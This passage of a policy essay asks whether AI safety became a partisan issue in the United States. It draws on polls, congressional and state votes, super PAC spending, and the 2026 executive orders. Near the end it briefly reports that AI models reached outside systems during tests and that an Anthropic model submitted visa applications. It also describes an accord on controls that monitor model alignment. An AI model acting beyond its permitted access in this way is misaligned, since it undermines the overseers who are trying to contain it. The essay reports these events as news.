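These results only partly fit the diploma divide. The education gap between the parties' voters grew greatly over the 25 years, but both parties cited science more often, and the overlap in what they cited stayed about the same. Republicans seem to have long used research selectively without rejecting it in general. Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may also study subjects that interest Democrats more, which would give Democratic committees more to cite.

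### The dispute over "woke AI"

AI safety was not obviously identified with any party when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* recounts that researchers had begun using the phrase about a decade earlier for the danger that an advanced system would pursue its own aims against humanity. Others studied whether algorithms treated people unfairly in lending, hiring and policing. After ChatGPT, companies added guardrails to keep chatbots from giving out bomb recipes, false claims or racial insults, and they called all of this safety. The methods also overlapped, since training that makes a model refuse to explain nerve gas can also make it refuse an offensive joke.

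In February 2024 Google's Gemini model drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of color. Google apologized and stopped the model from drawing people. Many conservatives took the pictures as proof that technology companies were building left-wing politics into AI. That spring Elon Musk said AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth was politically incorrect. In their July platform, Republicans made a similar charge against Biden's AI order, and a year later Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that his administration considered ideologically neutral.

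Researchers who worried about losing control of AI had little to do with Gemini's pictures. But they and the people involved with the pictures both used the word "safety", and Biden's order covered discrimination as well as weapons, so Republicans had little reason to distinguish between the two groups. Musk, however, supported California's bill on catastrophic AI risks in August 2024 while continuing to attack "woke" chatbots, which suggests that the two issues could have stayed separate.

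### Working with Democrats

Some AI safety advocates think working through the Biden administration was enough to create Republican opposition. They had offered technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats. Because executive orders have no co-sponsors, no Republican had a stake in Biden's order on AI, and Trump could promise to cancel it without losing support in his party. Critics inside the movement say advocates should have insisted on supporters from both parties, particularly for an order with such limited powers. Defenders of the order answer that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that the order got companies used to testing.

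The history of the US AI centre supports the critics, because the centre had backers in both parties and outlasted the order. Still, an advocate who met with Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them open to discussing catastrophic risks and waiting to learn the administration's position. Staff like these were rejecting Biden's policy more than the experts behind it, and opposition to a policy is easier to reverse.

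Nobody seems to have counted AI safety researchers' political donations as Kaurov and colleagues did for professors. More is known about donations by the field's funders. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, and in 2016 he pledged $20 million to help Democrats defeat Trump. Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded AI safety until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, gave roughly $40 million in that year's elections, mostly to Democrats. He later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much.

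Both men belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and considers rogue AI one of the gravest threats. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks called funding that came largely from this movement "propaganda money". When Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, its defenders included Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, according to 404 Media. In March 2026 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as Biden's term ended, and MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group, publicized the remark. These connections gave Sacks a way to present AI safety researchers' warnings as the work of Democrats, though they aren't evidence of how most of those researchers vote.

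### The removal of Collin Burns

Seven weeks later, the researcher Collin Burns apparently lost the top job at the US AI centre because he had worked at Anthropic. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, started as director on Monday, April 20, 2026. The White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The *Post*'s anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one added that some senior White House figures had not known of his selection in advance.

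*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department did not mention Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the decision a "dumb but predictable own goal" and thought Burns's association with Anthropic was obviously the reason for it. Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the post.

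The reported reason is believable, but it may not have been partisan. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) explains that Anthropic and the administration were in open conflict after talks about the Pentagon's use of the company's AI in classified settings broke down. The government had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials could have objected to a former Anthropic employee because of this conflict, without caring how he voted or what he thought about AI safety. They might also have worried that he would be testing his old employer's models, though nobody reported a similar concern about OpenAI.

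Other details also count against the idea that the White House was rejecting AI safety experts as Democrats. The Commerce Department had chosen Burns, and his replacement, Chris Fall, was another scientist, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Within a week of the removal, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's newest models despite the supply-chain label, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). But Sacks had been describing Anthropic as a refuge for Biden's staff, so the quarrel with the company had a partisan side. The episode strongly suggests that working for one company could disqualify an expert, but it supports little beyond that.

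### Experts whom Republicans still trust

Republicans do not seem to distrust experts simply for being educated. Economists have doctorates, and many teach at the same universities as climate scientists, yet Furnas told Northwestern University that the two parties cite some of the same economists on taxes, while overlapping little on race, gender or climate. Furnas and Wang find that research used by both parties is uncommon but unusually influential (*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, 2026). Republicans also have more confidence than Democrats in the military, whose officers mostly have degrees, and in the Supreme Court, whose members are all lawyers.

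The subject of the research seems to matter more than the researcher's education. *Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al.* cites evidence that conservatives have lost trust only in "impact" scientists, who study industry's harm to health and the environment. Gauchat found that conservatives were most negative about government funding of science and the use of science in social policy. Both findings resemble solution aversion, in that conservatives object to experts whose work leads to regulation.

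AI safety researchers propose limits on American companies, but they also look for security flaws and test Chinese models. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the administration praising the US AI centre. Budd (2026) cited its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and argued that more research by its "informed experts" would strengthen America's competitive position.

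### When each issue split

The education divide also came too late to have started the dispute over climate. House Republicans attacked climate models in 1995, and a gap between the parties' voters on the issue had opened by 2001. According to Hopkins's figures, white voters without degrees were still evenly divided between the parties around 2004.

The education divide between the parties opened too early to explain on its own why they came to differ in their confidence in public-health experts. Education already separated white voters sharply in the 2016 election, but the parties still had similar confidence in medical scientists in January 2019. Something else had to happen before they moved apart, and the pandemic is the obvious candidate. The education divide was wider than ever in early 2024, yet AI safety researchers still had support from Republican senators.

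A slow change in who belongs to each party can help explain why these breaks lasted, but not why they came decades apart. A Republican who attacked climate scientists in 1995 was addressing a party with many graduates, while by 2020 a politician who attacked Anthony Fauci could expect a far more receptive audience.

### Republicans who want AI rules

Distrust of educated elites does not always work against AI safety researchers, because the people who run AI companies are an elite too. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and one of his party's best-known populists, has spent years attacking large technology companies. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit the most advanced models to a federal testing program before release. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has called for state rules on AI.

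Hawley and DeSantis built their careers on the resentment that Grossmann and Hopkins describe, but on AI they want some of the same things as the researchers whom Sacks accused of spreading fear. Climate scientists had no similar chance of finding allies among Republican populists, because their proposals would have raised fuel prices for many of the voters those populists claim to represent.

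## Whether AI safety lost influence because of partisanship

If AI safety is following the same path as climate science, party leaders have already divided over it and their voters will divide over the next decade. Republicans who want AI rules, such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, would then become as rare as Republicans who support a carbon tax.

AI safety researchers may instead have lost to a few opponents: investors and companies that wanted fewer rules, officials who feared that rules would help China, and the faction around David Sacks that shaped AI policy in the White House. In that case, voters in both parties still want roughly the same thing, and new advisers could restore the researchers' influence even if the same party stayed in power.

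Polls showing that Democratic and Republican voters agree about AI in 2026 can't settle whether AI safety lost influence because of partisanship, since voters may not have divided yet. In 1997, two years after House Republicans held hearings on climate models, almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of warming had begun.

### Party views in Congress

In 2024, House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. At the end of the year, all 24 backed a report with more than 80 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Democratic member from Virginia, told the news site NOTUS that there had been "a real bipartisan push to do something."

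In 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor there, tested how much of this agreement was left. She collected public statements and bills from as many members of Congress as she could and sorted the members into three groups: generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed. She found enough material to place 256 of the 535 members, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans. She then emailed every member to ask whether she had placed them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and she moved some of them to a different group.

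Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans came out as positive and less than 15 percent as critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 percent came out as critical and less than 15 percent as positive.

Mathur calls her method subjective. It also leaves out more than half of Congress. Members who have said little about AI probably hold weaker views than those who speak about it, so the real division may be smaller than she found. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after her emails, many of them because their staff objected to the label. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive. Republicans seem more settled in their view than Democrats.

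The larger problem is that the database measures attitudes toward AI in general. It classed Republicans as positive on evidence such as an article by Senator Mike Lee supporting faster permits for AI infrastructure. But a senator can want more AI infrastructure and also want the government to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Ted Budd, who praised the US AI centre's research because it would make America more competitive, evidently saw no conflict between the two. No Republican who spoke to Mathur opposed all regulation.

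Many Republicans in the survey said they wanted few rules because of competition with China. Some Democrats told Mathur they worry about China too, so this concern alone can't explain why the parties differ. Donald Trump's position explains more of the difference. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back in Congress." If Republican members are following Trump rather than a settled conviction, their views could change when his do, and in June 2026 he ordered some additional oversight of AI companies.

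### Four partisan triggers

A study of state legislatures helps to explain how the division arose. The political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined AI laws from 2019 to 2022, when the subject was new and neither party had a fixed position on it. They identify four things that can set off a partisan fight, which they call triggers:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators from both parties will act on a new problem, such as secret software. They divide if someone describes AI as worsening a problem they already fight about, such as racial discrimination.
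- **The policy tool.** Requirements to notify people or ask their consent attract both parties. Tools that enlarge government or burden business tend to divide them.
- **The people involved.** Academics can keep both parties on board, while a contest between business associations and civil-rights groups tells legislators which side is theirs.
- **The policy area.** A bill takes on the existing alliances and quarrels of the field it lands in, such as criminal justice, education or insurance.

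Because AI fits into many fields, its advocates can choose the one where they expect the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping.

The evidence comes from a survey and four case studies. The survey went by email to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. The two parties gave similar answers to general questions. When asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65 percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67 percent chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise, and they gave much more weight to the views of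 private companies. But on ethical and social questions, legislators in both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to.

The case studies follow bills through hearings and votes.

| State and subject | Main problem in the debate | Requirement | Republican votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Secrecy, after the sponsors dropped racial bias | Public access to information about the software | Unanimous support |
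| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and consent | Notice to applicants, and their consent | Broad support |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to that law | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | A small group opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report the results | United opposition |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including privacy and bias | A pause on new purchases by police and public schools | Divided |

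The two Colorado laws make the best comparison because the stricter one, the 2022 law on facial recognition, won more Republican votes. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for it, and no academic appeared. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. The witnesses may not explain the whole difference in votes, because the 2022 law restricted government agencies, and Republicans are generally more comfortable restricting government than business.

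In Idaho, the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, helped Republicans draft the bill because risk-assessment software threatened its members' business.

Only about 2 percent of the legislators answered the survey, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers also studied only laws that passed, none of which concerned catastrophic risks. Their work therefore shows how an AI issue can become partisan, but not that AI safety did.

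Still, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI activated most of the triggers, because it required companies to submit reports and included measures against racial discrimination. Developers' lobbying was scattered in the years of the study but has since become far better organized. The Trump administration's focus on cyberattacks and biological weapons has moved model testing into national security, where Republicans are more comfortable but Democrats may be less so. In the 2021 survey, 65 percent of Democratic legislators and 29 percent of Republican legislators thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits.

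### The 99–1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation from a budget bill. House Republicans had written the ban, and Sacks supported it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had asked Congress to drop it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

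Nearly every Republican senator voted against the ban, although the industry's largest investors and the president's AI adviser wanted it. This is strong evidence that the issue did not divide simply along party lines.

The Senate's vote to remove the ban on state AI laws reflected less agreement than it appeared to, as did the 95–0 vote on climate treaties in 1997. Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate champion, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. According to Mathur, the proposal had become so unpopular that Senate Republicans hardly had a choice. Many senators were defending state laws on child safety or on copying musicians' voices, and few were thinking about tests of frontier models.

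Trump then pursued much of the same goal without Congress by issuing an order against state AI laws in December 2025. In February 2026 the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, that would make large AI developers publish safety plans. These disputes between a Republican White House and Republican governors and legislators are better evidence that one faction of the party defeated the safety researchers than that the whole party did.

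### What voters think

Polls from 2025 and 2026 asked Democrats and Republicans about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) covers concern, and YouGov (2026) covers the pace of AI. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports whether voters chose protecting the public or promoting innovation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) covers regulation, and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers confidence.

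| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
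| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |

Republican and Democratic voters are similarly worried about AI, but they differ more when a question mentions companies or the government. The 24-point gap on regulation is about as wide as the gap in confidence in scientists after the pandemic. On regulation, however, Republicans lean the same way as Democrats, though their 53 percent majority is small enough that it could be due to sampling error.

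The near-equal concern in June 2025 may also have been temporary, because Republicans were becoming less worried and Democrats more. In 2023, about 59 percent of Republicans were worried, compared with about 46 percent of Democrats, up from 31 percent in 2021. By June 2025, Republicans' concern had fallen nine points and Democrats' had risen another five. If both trends continued after that, Democrats would now be clearly more worried.

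In 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans. People commonly trust the government more when their own party runs it, so this reversal is little evidence of a change in their views on AI.

The change in views of companies is harder to dismiss, because control of the companies had not changed. Republicans and Democrats were one point apart in their distrust of AI companies in 2024 and 12 points apart by 2026. The annual Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations found almost the same change for OpenAI, which scored one point higher with Republicans than with Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

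Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point, despite its public dispute with the Trump administration and Sacks's portrayal of it as a refuge for Biden's staff. If Republican voters had learned to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Anthropic should have one of the widest gaps. But these voters may not have heard much about the company. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 6 percent of adults use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT.

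Republicans have not simply adopted Trump's enthusiasm for AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year. This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans still trust businesses on this more than other groups do.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In April 2026, 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026). The Annenberg researchers asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have done better than Trump on each of eight subjects. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation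 and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Matthew Levendusky, who helped run the survey, concluded that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do." In his work on sorting, he found that voters often adjust to their party's position.

Voters already divide by party on one question, international coordination, much as in the dispute over the Kyoto treaty. Six in ten Democrats want the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans want it to act alone. None of these polls covered compulsory tests before a model's release, or trust in the researchers who call for them. People who want "regulation" may care only about jobs, privacy or electricity bills.

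### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors funded two opposing networks of super PACs in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit related to Public First (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, but its chief executive,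 Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million total in some headlines came mostly from the cryptocurrency industry. By late June, groups that favored safeguards had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from groups that wanted fewer rules, according to Fortune (2026).

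Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent between $21 million and $23 million, by different counts, on one Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had punished a legislator for an AI law, but the winner did not oppose such laws. Because both men were Democrats, the contest doesn't show how the parties differ.

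Elsewhere both networks won most of their primaries. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported had won, one had lost and two were still waiting for their primaries. A group can easily produce such a record by supporting candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto super PACs spread small sums among such candidates, which also rewards loyal politicians.

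Both networks became cautious in the autumn. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, in Sledge's analysis, and observers told him that the companies had noticed how much voters disliked AI and data centers. The results in several of the closest races were:

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group, for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
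| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 from Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts |
| Florida, 25th district | About $260,000 from Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 from Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 from Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D) |

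The Colorado figure comes from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the others come from Sataua. In Florida, the network that wanted fewer rules supported the Democrat, and the network that wanted more rules supported the Republican.

Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, but so did many other Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of that victory to anger over data centers. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes were more about land, water and power bills than dangerous models, so safety researchers can't count them all as support.

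### Whether money or party predicts a politician's position

If campaign money determined what politicians think about AI, candidates with the same sponsor should hold similar views regardless of party. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the available evidence suggests that party predicts their views better than sponsor does.

Trump and his party had promised to cancel Biden's AI order more than a year before Leading the Future existed. Both networks also support candidates in both parties, while the parties' members hold sharply different views of AI.

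Leading the Future's spending is less partisan than it first looks. By July 2026 it had spent $9.3 million for Republicans, $7.2 million for Democrats, $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans, according to Citation Needed, White's newsletter. Nearly all the money spent against Democrats went to attacking Bores.

Money probably mattered more in other ways. Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, and Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July. Sacks then got a White House job that let him shape AI policy without persuading Congress. The prospect of hostile spending may explain some of the reluctance Mathur encountered among Democrats. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told her that the AI industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress." Some Democrats also had principled reasons, including fear of falling behind China.

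Neither explanation predicted the outcome of the proposed ban on state AI laws. Wealthy AI investors, the White House and House Republicans all wanted the ban, but 99 senators voted against it.

### Britain's institute as a comparison

Britain faced many of the same pressures as the United States, but without the same party conflict. Its government also worries about China, wants AI companies to invest, and removed the word "safety" from its institute's name in early 2025. Yet the British institute has far more money and staff than the US AI centre, and its influence has grown. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's adviser on AI, while Sacks, an investor, held the comparable job in Washington.

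The American centre had less money than the British institute before the change of president, so the funding gap is not evidence that partisanship weakened the centre. The centre's budget of $10 million a year dates from Biden's presidency. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside an initial £100 million for the task force that became the British institute.

Researchers' access to government is a fairer basis for comparing Britain and the United States. In Britain, Labour kept the AI safety institute that the Conservatives had founded, and neither party had promised voters that it would undo the other's work. In the United States, researchers' access to the White House depended on one president's staff and ended when those staff left.

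Britain is an imperfect comparison because most of the leading AI companies are American, so British ministers face fewer domestic firms that strict rules would burden. Agreement between the parties has also not given British researchers a legal mandate. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any. British and American companies still give the institute access to their models voluntarily.

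### How far each explanation fits, and how to test it

Among political leaders, AI safety has become partisan in some of the ways climate science did. Congress divided within about three years, and Trump cancelled the reporting duty to keep a promise in his party's platform, so that loss was partisan. But Republican leaders mostly attacked regulation and what they saw as left-wing bias. They did not recruit a panel of counter-experts to deny that advanced models could be dangerous, and their administration continued to test for some of the dangers. The faction around Sacks explains the harsher measures, such as the campaign against state laws, better than partisanship does.

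Voters' views so far fit the other explanation, since most people in both parties are worried about AI and want the government to act. The growing gap between the parties over AI companies is the clearest sign that this could change. Levendusky's findings suggest that it might not, because people tend to resist their party's cues on subjects that affect them personally, and AI now affects their jobs, children and electricity bills.

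Surveys could show whether voters are responding to AI safety as they did to climate. In climate polls, the Republicans who claimed to know the most about warming were the most doubtful of it. If AI safety follows that pattern, Republicans who pay close attention to politics should become less worried about AI than those who ignore politics, and surveys that re-interview the same people should show individuals changing their minds. Trump's June 2026 order offers another test. Republicans who take their views from him should have become more supportive of government oversight after it, while those with firm opinions of their own should have changed little.

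The new Democratic majority in Congress could hold a recorded vote on mandatory testing of frontier models, leaving out the discrimination measures that divided the parties over Biden's order. If nearly all Republicans opposed even this narrower bill, the parties would be divided over more than Biden's other policies. If Republicans split, with members who work on national security voting in favor, the researchers would still have allies in both parties.

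## Whether experts regain influence after a reversal

A government can revive a policy without restoring the influence of the experts who first argued for it. In 2026 the Trump administration returned to testing frontier models before release, about sixteen months after Trump cancelled Biden's AI order. That same year the US AI centre, where the government's own AI safety researchers work, lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish.

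### Claude Mythos and the postponed order

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Because criminals could use it to break into the programs it was meant to help companies repair, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the risk, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order*.

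The White House then began deciding who could use Mythos, without any published rule, and stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and found it almost as capable.

Officials disagreed about what a regular system should look like. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested something like the government's approval process for new drugs, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. The Commerce Department wanted its AI centre to keep leading the tests, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead them instead. The agencies had a reasonable argument, because the centre's staff did not always have access to classified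 information or the most advanced knowledge of hacking.

The resulting draft order invited companies to submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but he called off the ceremony while executives were on their way to Washington, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had phoned him to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would amount to licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

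Republican voters largely supported government oversight of AI. In a poll released the next day by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 percent of them favored government tests before release, and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block a model that threatened national security. A poll by an advocacy group warrants some caution, but more than 60 prominent Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had made a similar demand in an open letter that week.

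### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", selected organizations that receive it early to strengthen their defenses. The public release may come later.

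| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory reports | Voluntary |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Threshold | Computing operations, published in the order | Hacking ability, measured by classified tests |
| Who sets the threshold | The Commerce Department | The director of the NSA |
| What the government receives | The company's own test results | Access to the model |

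The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order shortens the period from 90 days to 30 and adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the security agencies must consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period and reports that he also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the May draft already had such a clause.

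Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The administration had restored only part of what it dismantled. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. On the other hand, officials learn more by running a model themselves than by reading a company's report about it. Under Biden, they could run models only through the AI institute's separate agreements with companies.

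### The August framework and the September accord

On August 3 an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework for these tests. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day.

By then the problem had grown beyond people using AI to hack. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had reached outside systems during tests. On September 29 the leaders of those three companies, Google, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump ordered agencies to use for AI that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should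 establish:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, and that keep it from hacking into systems on its own.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

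The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force told AI companies to report such incidents.

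On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their board committees' first meetings by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

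### The US AI centre in 2026

In early May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Within weeks the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation, as The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

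In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That month the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. The centre, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department lifted the restriction at the end of the month.

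Other evidence suggests that the centre had less influence than its British counterpart. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their new models, they listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The centre may have found some that the companies kept private, so these documents are not a reliable measure of its skill. Its staff still included Paul Christiano, and Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

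Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who directs NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October Fall joined a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Members of both parties complained about the treatment of the centre. Ted Budd, the Republican senator who had praised its work on Chinese models, asked the White House in June to let it publish again. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic House member, asked Lutnick why the centre had lost its directors and why its reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI plan had recommended covering.

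The centre has continued to publish some work, despite news reports that it had stopped. NIST lists assessments of Chinese models released in June and August, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. It lists no new assessment of an American model from the same months, so the public can read the centre's recent findings about Chinese models but not about the models most Americans use.

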